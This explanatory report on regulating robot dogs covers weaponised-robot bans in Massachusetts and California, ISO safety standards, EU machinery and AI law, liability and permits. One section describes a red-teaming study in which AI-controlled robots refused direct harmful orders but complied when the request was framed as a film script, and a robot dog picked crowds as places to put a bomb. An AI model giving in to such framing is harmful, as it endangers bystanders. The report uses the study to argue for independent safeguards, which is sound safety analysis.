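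The exception for training also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers training to destroy property but doesn't mention bomb disposal, so a bomb squad practising on a dummy device might technically break the law.

The House version would give the public less information about unarmed robots than the Senate's draft. The Senate's draft requires police to report every use of a robot and to get a warrant before sending one anywhere an officer would need a warrant. In the House version, both duties apply only to robots with a weapon or a disrupter, a device for breaking up bombs. Neither duty would apply to a Spot with only a camera, although ordinary search law would still apply to the officers who sent it.

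The bill then stalled in the Senate Ways and Means Committee, which it had reached on 21 May. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after the formal session had ended. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's overview from July, mentions that legislators could also add the proposal to a larger economic development bill.

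Boston Dynamics has backed the legislation. One of its lawyers testified for the Senate version in July 2025, alongside two industry groups (Wessling, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, 2025). The company has a commercial interest as well as an ethical one. It has said in a statement that the law would "bring stability to an emerging market", and a ban would also bind competitors that never signed the letter.

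### California's veto and other states

California came closer to passing a law. Boston Dynamics was the source of the bill there too, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), which listed no known opposition in June 2024. CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024) explains that the penalty was only a fine of $100 to $2,000. Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* reported that both chambers passed the bill with no votes against it, but that police groups objected at the last minute because it had no exception for law enforcement.

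Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 2681 in September 2024. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he supported the bill's aim but wanted police to be able to use "less-lethal force" by robot, for example to drive an armed suspect out of a building. The Massachusetts bill would ban the same tactic if the robot used tear gas or rubber bullets.

Legislators elsewhere disagree about whether a ban should cover the police. A New York bill would exempt them, while a Montana proposal would not, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In July 2026, Mintz described the Massachusetts proposal as the furthest along in the country. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans still had no laws to protect them from police who use armed drones and robots.

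### The argument for a ban

The argument for banning armed robots has four premises: weapons make a robot's errors and hijackings lethal, operating from a distance makes people readier to use force, responsibility for harm becomes unclear, and armed robots damage public trust in useful ones.

The Policing Project, which studies police regulation, mentions misfires and hacking among the dangers of armed robots. A hijacked Vision 60 carrying a rifle could shoot someone from 30 metres away. An unarmed one would have to reach them first, which would take ten seconds at its top speed of three metres per second and might give them time to get behind a door.

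Legs add a problem of their own, because the robot's body tilts as it walks or recovers from a slip. If it tilts by an angle $\theta$ between aiming and firing, a shot at distance $d$ misses by about

$$e = d\,\tan\theta$$

If an armed robot tilts by 3 degrees as it fires, the shot moves by 1.6 metres at a range of 30 metres, enough to hit a bystander next to the target. A stabilised gun mount would reduce the error, and so would a rule against firing while the robot is walking.

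Supporters of arming can reply that a remote operator still decides when to shoot, so a planning or gait error can't fire the gun. This protects against many software errors if the trigger really is separate from the rest of the software, but not against hijacking, because the intruder may then decide when to shoot. The Vision 60's control app had three serious flaws with no announced fix, and one of them let anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi network steer it. Even if the trigger had its own secure link, an intruder could turn the robot just as the operator fired. The risk of hijacking therefore seems a strong reason not to arm any robot on a network.

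Distance may also make force feel less serious. The Policing Project describes the worry that officers will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. The best objection to this worry is that a robot can wait in situations where an officer might have to shoot.

Robots can keep officers out of danger during a siege. That is a good reason to send them in, but it weakens the case for arming them, because nobody has to shoot if nobody is in danger while the robot waits. A gun on the robot would matter mainly when the suspect is about to hurt someone else, as in Dallas. In such a case, a total ban could lead to a hostage's death. A city would have to weigh that rare case against the risks of keeping an armed robot ready all year.

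Newsom's example is harder for supporters of a ban to answer, since tear gas from a robot might end a siege without gunfire. But operators might come to use tear gas too easily because it seems less serious than a bullet. A narrow exception for armed suspects in barricaded buildings, with a public report after each use, might be a reasonable compromise.

Opponents of new laws can say that existing law on force already holds an officer responsible for shooting someone through a robot, and that a court can decide whether the shooting was justified. This argument is convincing when the officer controls the robot directly, but less so when software performs more of the task. With China's robot wolves, software finds the target and the operator approves the attack. If the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the operator can blame the software and the maker can blame the operator. A law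 could solve much of this problem by making the operator's agency liable in every case, so unclear responsibility is a better argument for liability rules than for a ban.

The Policing Project also warns that harm from armed robots could cause a backlash against unarmed ones, including those used for search and rescue. This is plausible, since public anger in New York ended the lease of an unarmed Digidog. That case also suggests that keeping weapons off a robot isn't enough to make people trust it.

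Even if a ban protected public trust, rivals might arm their robots anyway. In 2024, US lawmakers asked for a study of China's armed robot dogs (Shane, *Chinese military’s rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*, 2024). One country also can't easily keep the technology to itself. According to the Reuters investigation, Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on openly published research that the US Army had helped to fund.

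This objection is strong for armies. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators killed five Russian soldiers with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles carrying heavy machine guns, without sending any troops. An army that gave up such weapons while others kept them would put more of its own soldiers at risk. The objection is very weak for the police, because a robot wolf in the Chinese army is no threat to officers in Boston.

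### Banning weapons or banning autonomous firing

A ban on weapons would cover many more robots than a ban on autonomous firing, in which software selects a target and shoots without a person's approval.

| Use | Total ban on weapons | Ban on autonomous firing | Massachusetts bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist fires a gun on a robot dog by phone | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Police officer shoots a suspect by remote control | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
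| Soldier approves a target that software has found | Banned | Allowed | Exempt |
| Army robot selects a target and fires by itself | Banned | Banned | Exempt |

Armies are more likely to accept a ban on autonomous firing, because they could keep robots like the wolves as long as a person approved each attack. Guariglia notes that autonomous weapons were also the subject of United Nations talks in November 2026. But a ban on autonomous firing would be hard to verify. A robot that already finds and aims at targets might need only a software change to fire without approval, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

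A ban on weapons is easier to check, and the case for one is much stronger for civilians and police, with an exception for bomb disposal. It would also help bystanders more, because someone who meets a robot dog with a rifle in the street can't tell whether a person or a program controls the trigger and has no safe way to find out.

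## Safety standards, law and proposals for wider limits

Most robot dogs carry no weapon, so even a total ban on arming them would not settle how they should walk, stop and keep clear of children. Technical standards and product safety law deal with those questions. A standard is a set of agreed requirements that makers usually follow by choice, although lawmakers can treat a product that meets it as complying with the law. The standards for legged robots are unfinished and suit fenced factories much better than pavements.

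### Which standard covers a robot dog

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with actively controlled stability. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to such robots however many legs, wheels or arms they have. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards were not enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and the ones for industrial robot arms do not address the risks of moving about.

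In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, the stage at which ISO's specialists comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that is helping draft the standard. That would put publication around mid-2028.

The draft covers only industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out any robot whose speed and direction a person alone controls. The standard would cover a Spot that follows a recorded route round a fenced substation, but not one that an operator steers round it with a joystick. Perhaps the drafters expect the driver to avoid collisions, but a robot dog balances itself even when a person steers it.

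For other settings, ISO refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of a new edition on 24 July 2025, according to its *Robotics*. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the draft as awaiting approval in June 2026.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition, has clauses on power failure, instability during travel, collisions, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. For most hazards, the maker follows the same steps: design the hazard out, add safeguards, warn users about any remaining risk, and check that the measures work. For falls on stairs, for example, a maker might program the robot to sit before it loses power, add sensors that keep it off occupied stairs, and tell staff to close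 the staircase. The draft also calls for makers to consider whether the figures in some older standards, such as the speeds at which people reach towards machinery, suit elderly people and children.

The 2024 draft excludes toys, robots faster than 20 km an hour, "military or public force application robots", and any robot made before publication. It also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic. It covers a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within scope, so a general-purpose model might be covered even when a police force buys it.

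| Use of a robot dog | ISO 25785-1 (committee draft) | ISO 13482 (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a recorded route in a fenced substation | Yes | No |
| Operator steers it in the same substation | No | No |
| Patrols a shopping centre by itself | No | Yes, if the maker intends such use |
| Carries parcels across a road | No | Yes, but with no requirements for traffic |
| Police steer it down a residential street | No | Not if the maker built it for police; otherwise its other intended uses decide |

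Whether a standard applies depends heavily on the maker's stated intention for the robot. A Spot that police steer along a street might fall under neither standard, because one does not cover that setting and the other may not cover Spot, given where Boston Dynamics says the robot is meant to be used.

ISO has finished a standard for measuring how well legged robots walk, ISO 18646-5, which ISO's *Robotics* (2026) dates to July 2026. *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* describes the standard as a set of test methods, from which users choose, for robots with two, four or more legs. The same page states that the standard is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements.

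A walking test can't show that a robot is safe, because safety depends on what happens when the robot fails. Suppose two robots each climb a test slope 99 times out of 100. On the failed attempt, one sits down and the other rolls to the bottom. They have the same success rate, but only the first would be tolerable on a ramp above a pushchair. A buyer who sees a good ISO 18646-5 result on a data sheet could easily mistake it for a safety certificate.

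ISO may close some of these gaps with ISO 25874, which covers safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* listed it as a working draft in January 2026. The draft allows for people of any age or ability, but it excludes robots already covered by ISO 13482.

### Tests in a library, a park and an underpass

A German group found existing standards of little help when it tried to test robots for public places. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, published in September 2026, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues assessed three robots, none of which walked on legs: a humanoid that recommends books in a library, a waist-high cleaner that picks up litter in a park, and a sweeper in a station underpass.

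Each robot's team proposed its own measures of task performance, interaction, safety and economic viability. A panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists then revised them. Every robot had one day of tests under controlled conditions and, months later, one day in a real public place.

Safety engineers normally decide how reliable a protective function must be based on how badly a failure could injure someone, how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm. Industrial standards assume these people are healthy adults who know the risks of their workplace. A small child in a park doesn't know the risks or move away in time. The standard test objects, which imitate things like adult legs, don't represent children either.

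The panel therefore made four test pieces for the park robot:

- a standing five-year-old, represented by a cylinder on top of a tapering cone, one metre tall in all
- a squatting five-year-old, represented by a cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm wide
- a hiking pole 2 cm thick, because a robot that hits one may make its owner fall
- the leg of a charcoal grill, represented by a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick

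The panel used denim or a cloth that reflects little light to cover everything except the pipe. A robot that knocks over a grill could scatter embers among people it never touches. Even safety laser scanners have difficulty detecting thin, shiny metal.

The park robot's camera usually detected the test pieces but missed the grill leg. The camera was also not safety-rated, so the robot's certified protection against collisions came from its bumper. The testers drove the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second, its normal autonomous speed. When a person steered it remotely, it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. This result is awkward for the drafters of ISO 25785-1, because they exclude robots that a person steers.

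Speed matters so much because the energy of a moving robot grows with its square:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,v^{2}$$

A 32.7 kg Spot has about 1.5 joules of kinetic energy at 0.3 metres per second and 42 joules, or 28 times as much, at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second. A bumper that is adequate for a slow cleaning robot might do very little to protect a person hit by a robot dog.

The underpass sweeper passed its tests. It detected obstacles with a certified laser scanner, halted when someone pressed the stop button, and stopped before the edge of a staircase. The library robot stayed attached to its charger, so the panel considered complex tests unnecessary. There was not enough time to test the electrical safety of any of the three robots.

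The panel also ended the safety tests before the robots went among the public, reasoning that nobody had changed the robots since the controlled trials. The park robot was tested with test pieces on artificial grass in Stuttgart, then worked on a real lawn in Munich with no further safety tests. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that the panel struggled to test safety beyond stairs and obstacle detection. With a day per event and only a few runs, the results are weak evidence of how safe these three robots are, but better evidence of gaps in standards. The group concludes that few standards, if any, apply to robots in public spaces.

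A similar trial for a robot dog would need other test pieces, such as a dog's lead, which is as thin as the grill leg and is held by a person. It would also need a different stop test. The wheeled robots passed if they stopped immediately, but a robot that falls when it loses power could pass that test and still land on someone.

### What the law requires on a pavement

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (current text on EUR-Lex, 2026), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine. The old directive still covers robots that reach the EU market before that date, according to Baker McKenzie (2025), so a robot dog sold this month could be used in public for years under the older rules.

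Autonomous mobile machinery must now let a supervisor receive information about it remotely, according to HMS Networks, which sells industrial networking equipment. The company presents this new requirement as part of stopping such machines safely from a distance. A maker of robot dogs that follow recorded routes would have to provide this function. The supervisor would still need a working link and a good enough view to choose the right kind of stop.

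The EU's AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, changed the Act's dates and its treatment of machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the high-risk requirements for machinery will move into the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't need two separate assessments. The European Commission has to write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

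| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems |
| Around mid-2028 | ISO 25785-1 is due |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for high-risk machinery apply by this date |

For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without its detailed AI requirements. In the meantime, makers can use standards written for the AI Act where these exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that makers must carry out a risk assessment even without such standards, and should take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

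Many robot dogs may never count as high-risk machinery. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, includes a UK government memorandum that sets out two conditions for high-risk status. The AI must have a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment. A learned gait seems to meet the first condition because its failure could make the robot fall on someone, while software that only reads gauges does not. But the high-risk rules don't cover a robot outside the listed categories, however its gait was trained, and the UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify as high-risk at present.

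Facial recognition could also bring a robot dog under the AI Act, since the Act lists biometric systems separately. If a maker has sold even one unit of a model before the deadline for these rules, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Robot dogs receive frequent software updates, so makers and regulators could well disagree about which updates count as significant changes.

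Police robots may be exempt from the EU machinery rules. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, which covers the 2021 proposal for the regulation, lists an exclusion for machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". This might cover a model designed only for police, but probably not an ordinary Spot, because Boston Dynamics sells the same machine to factories.

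The machinery rules govern which robot dogs a maker may sell, but other law determines where owners may take them, including whether they may use a pavement. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that German road traffic law can apply to a mobile robot in public, depending on what it does there.

Great Britain still uses machinery regulations from 2008. It also accepts machines that meet the EU's requirements, and the government plans to update its own rules to match them. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation directly. A robot dog that meets the EU requirements can therefore be sold in both places.

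The United States has no comprehensive legislation on robots and relies on guidelines for particular sectors, according to Frey and colleagues. The rules for a robot dog on an American pavement depend on the state, the city and the owner, which is why weapons bills and police oversight rules differ so much. China has combined industrial policy with production targets. Its industry ministry aimed for mass production of humanoids by 2025 and world leadership by 2027. Those targets encourage companies to build robots but do not regulate how they are used, such as how far a shop's robot dog should keep from customers.

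### Who is liable for an injury

Suppose a robot dog on patrol knocks a woman over and breaks her ankle. If the operator set the speed too high for a crowded street, she would most naturally claim against the operator's employer. If the gait was faulty, she might claim against the maker, and if the error came from a language model's assessment of the scene, against the company that trained the model. She would first have to find out which of these happened, and the evidence would be in logs she does not have and in an unreadable locomotion policy.

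Barez also asks who should take the blame and finds no settled answer. Product liability, warranty and consumer protection laws seem to apply to AI-powered robots, but nobody has tested them in these situations. Barez expects companies to prioritize fast deployment over careful engineering until regulators explicitly assign liability.

The risk assessment that Taylor Wessing describes could help an injured person's case in the EU. Boston Dynamics warns in its manuals about stopping a quadruped on stairs, and researchers have published test pieces that represent small children. A maker that ignored both would find it harder to argue that the accident was unforeseeable.

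A simpler solution would be to make the operator's organisation pay the injured person first, then recover the money from the maker or the model's developer if one of them was at fault. The organisation chose to bring the robot onto the pavement and can buy insurance. This would be a real burden for a small security firm, which might have to pay for a defect it had no way to detect and then face the expense of suing a manufacturer on another continent. The firm is still better placed to bear that burden than the injured person.

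### Rules that scale with ability

Frey and colleagues suggest that requirements should increase with what a robot can do. Robots that only walk would probably need minimal oversight, those that handle objects in one field of work would need moderate oversight, and those with general manipulation or social skills would need comprehensive oversight. They aim to protect people as the risks grow without stifling early innovation. Under this system, a university with a Go2 would face far less paperwork than a company selling a robot carer.

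Walking can be dangerous by itself, as a fall on stairs or the near-collision in Project Fetch illustrates. It seems odd to give the least oversight to a robot that can only walk when, according to the same review, nobody can yet certify that ability.

The proposal would work better if oversight depended on the place as well as the robot's abilities, so that a Spot needed little approval inside a fence and more outside it. A defender could argue that "minimal" does not mean none, that product safety law would still apply, and that most walking robots inspect industrial sites with few strangers nearby. These arguments are convincing for a gas plant but not for a crowded station staircase.

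Even with that change, the scale would suit police robots poorly. Seattle's bomb squad robot has an arm and opens doors, so it would presumably need moderate oversight. If the squad removed the arm, the robot would drop to the lowest level, although its camera and microphone would record just as much. When a police robot only walks and records, people worry mainly about where officers send it and what happens to the recordings. Its physical abilities matter less, except that its legs let it carry a camera up to someone's flat.

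Privacy and search laws could address those concerns separately, and a product regulator may be the wrong body to decide when police can enter a building. But this approach works only where such laws exist and somebody enforces them. A city council shouldn't relax its oversight of the police because the machine has a low risk rating.

Frey and colleagues also worry that strict rules might put Western manufacturers at a disadvantage against Asian ones. Rules on how robots are used largely avoid this problem because they apply regardless of manufacturer. For example, a speed limit in a shopping street applies to anyone operating a robot there, whether Boston Dynamics or Unitree made it.

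### Safety layers outside the AI model

Besides the protective zones around people, Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works even if the AI model fails.

Barez and colleagues don't want to rely on the model, and one of their experiments shows why. Using only text prompts, they tried to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do dangerous things. The robots refused direct orders, such as to hit a person, but complied when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog chose crowds of people as the best places to put a bomb.

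The most serious problem with an independent brake is that a robot dog needs working software to stop gently. On many of these robots, the controller that keeps the robot balanced while it sits down is now a learned policy. The brake could therefore be independent of the language model but still depend on another learned program on board.

Engineers could reduce this dependence with a hand-written sitting routine on a separate computer, and a power cut if the robot is still upright a few seconds later. The robot might still fall on a slope or a staircase, but a stop mechanism that sometimes causes a fall is much better than one that a film script can disable.

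The bomb trial also shows that a robot dog's safety layers, which guard against collisions, may not stop someone from using it to cause harm. The robot could approach a crowd slowly and stay a metre from everyone without triggering these layers. Restricting who can instruct the robot and what it can carry would be more useful in such cases than better brakes.

The cleaner's bumper in the park tests was a safety layer of the kind Barez has in mind, since it did not depend on the camera recognising anyone. But the impact force was acceptable only at low speed, which suggests that a robot dog with a bumper or a protective zone would also need a speed cap that neither the planner nor a person with a joystick could raise. Of the three proposals, this one seems the most ready to adopt, because it doesn't require regulators to predict what the next language model will do.

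### Permits and pauses

Frey and colleagues observe that if a politician announced plans to change society radically, the public would demand a say. They question what democratic mandate engineers and their funders have for robots that might do the same. A permit for public deployment, which they do not propose, would be one way to give people a say. A city could approve a robot for particular streets and set its top speed, its hours, the number of robots per operator and the insurance it must carry. A pause would go further and keep robots out of public places until some condition was met.

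The problem with both proposals is that a city would want proof of safety before admitting the robots, but much of that proof can come only from robots working among people. By the same calculation as for falls, showing with 95% confidence that injuries happen less than once per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an injury. Ten robots working four hours a day would need more than 20 years. A thousand robots would need only 75 days, but the city would have to admit them all before it knew whether they were safe.

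A city can partly avoid this problem by counting events that happen more often, such as falls, emergency stops and people having to jump aside. Testing ten robots for about eight days could show that they fall less than once per 100 hours. If they passed, the city could allow more robots and set a stricter limit. A low rate of falls doesn't prove a low rate of injuries, but a robot that fell often would lose its permit before many people had encountered it.

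The results would also apply mainly to the place where they were collected. Barez points out that policymakers tend to borrow their ideas about robots from self-driving cars, which operate on mapped roads with lanes and signals. Most places where robot dogs might work have no such structure. A good record in a wide pedestrian street is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a narrow one with steps, and a permit should probably name the site.

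If a pause is to last until a safety standard is published, the choice of standard matters. ISO 25785-1 would be a poor choice because it will not cover places open to the public. The new edition of ISO 13482 would be better, although it may leave out police robots. A pause would also need an exception for emergencies, so that a technician does not have to approach a bomb when a suitable robot is available.

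A general pause seems excessive for a slow robot with an attendant beside it. It is easier to justify for robots that patrol among the public with no operator in sight, because the people they meet have no practical way to stop them. Permits could treat the two cases differently without banning either. Permits would cost small companies more relative to their size, so a city might reasonably charge less for a short trial with one or two robots.

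### Limits on research and limits on use

All three proposals mainly restrict use. Limits on research need a different justification, because researchers can keep strangers away from a robot in a laboratory but not on a street. EU lawmakers have recognised this difference, and the 2021 machinery proposal that EU Monitor describes also excluded machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

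Some research takes place in public, though. The Austin researchers put Spot at a busy campus crossing, where people encountered it before anyone asked them to take part in a survey. Passers-by can be hurt tripping over a university's robot just as they can with a company's, so public trials should need the same kind of permit as a delivery service, perhaps with lighter conditions when researchers stay close enough to intervene.

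The case for restricting laboratory work is that its results spread and nobody can take them back. Unitree, for example, built on published research, which a city can't withdraw as it can a permit.

But research also produced sturdier gaits and the adversarial tests that expose their weaknesses. Halting research on walking would leave tens of thousands of robots in use with gaits that nobody was improving, so it would probably make pavements less safe for some years. Restrictions on research are easier to defend for software with few peaceful uses, such as programs that aim guns at people.
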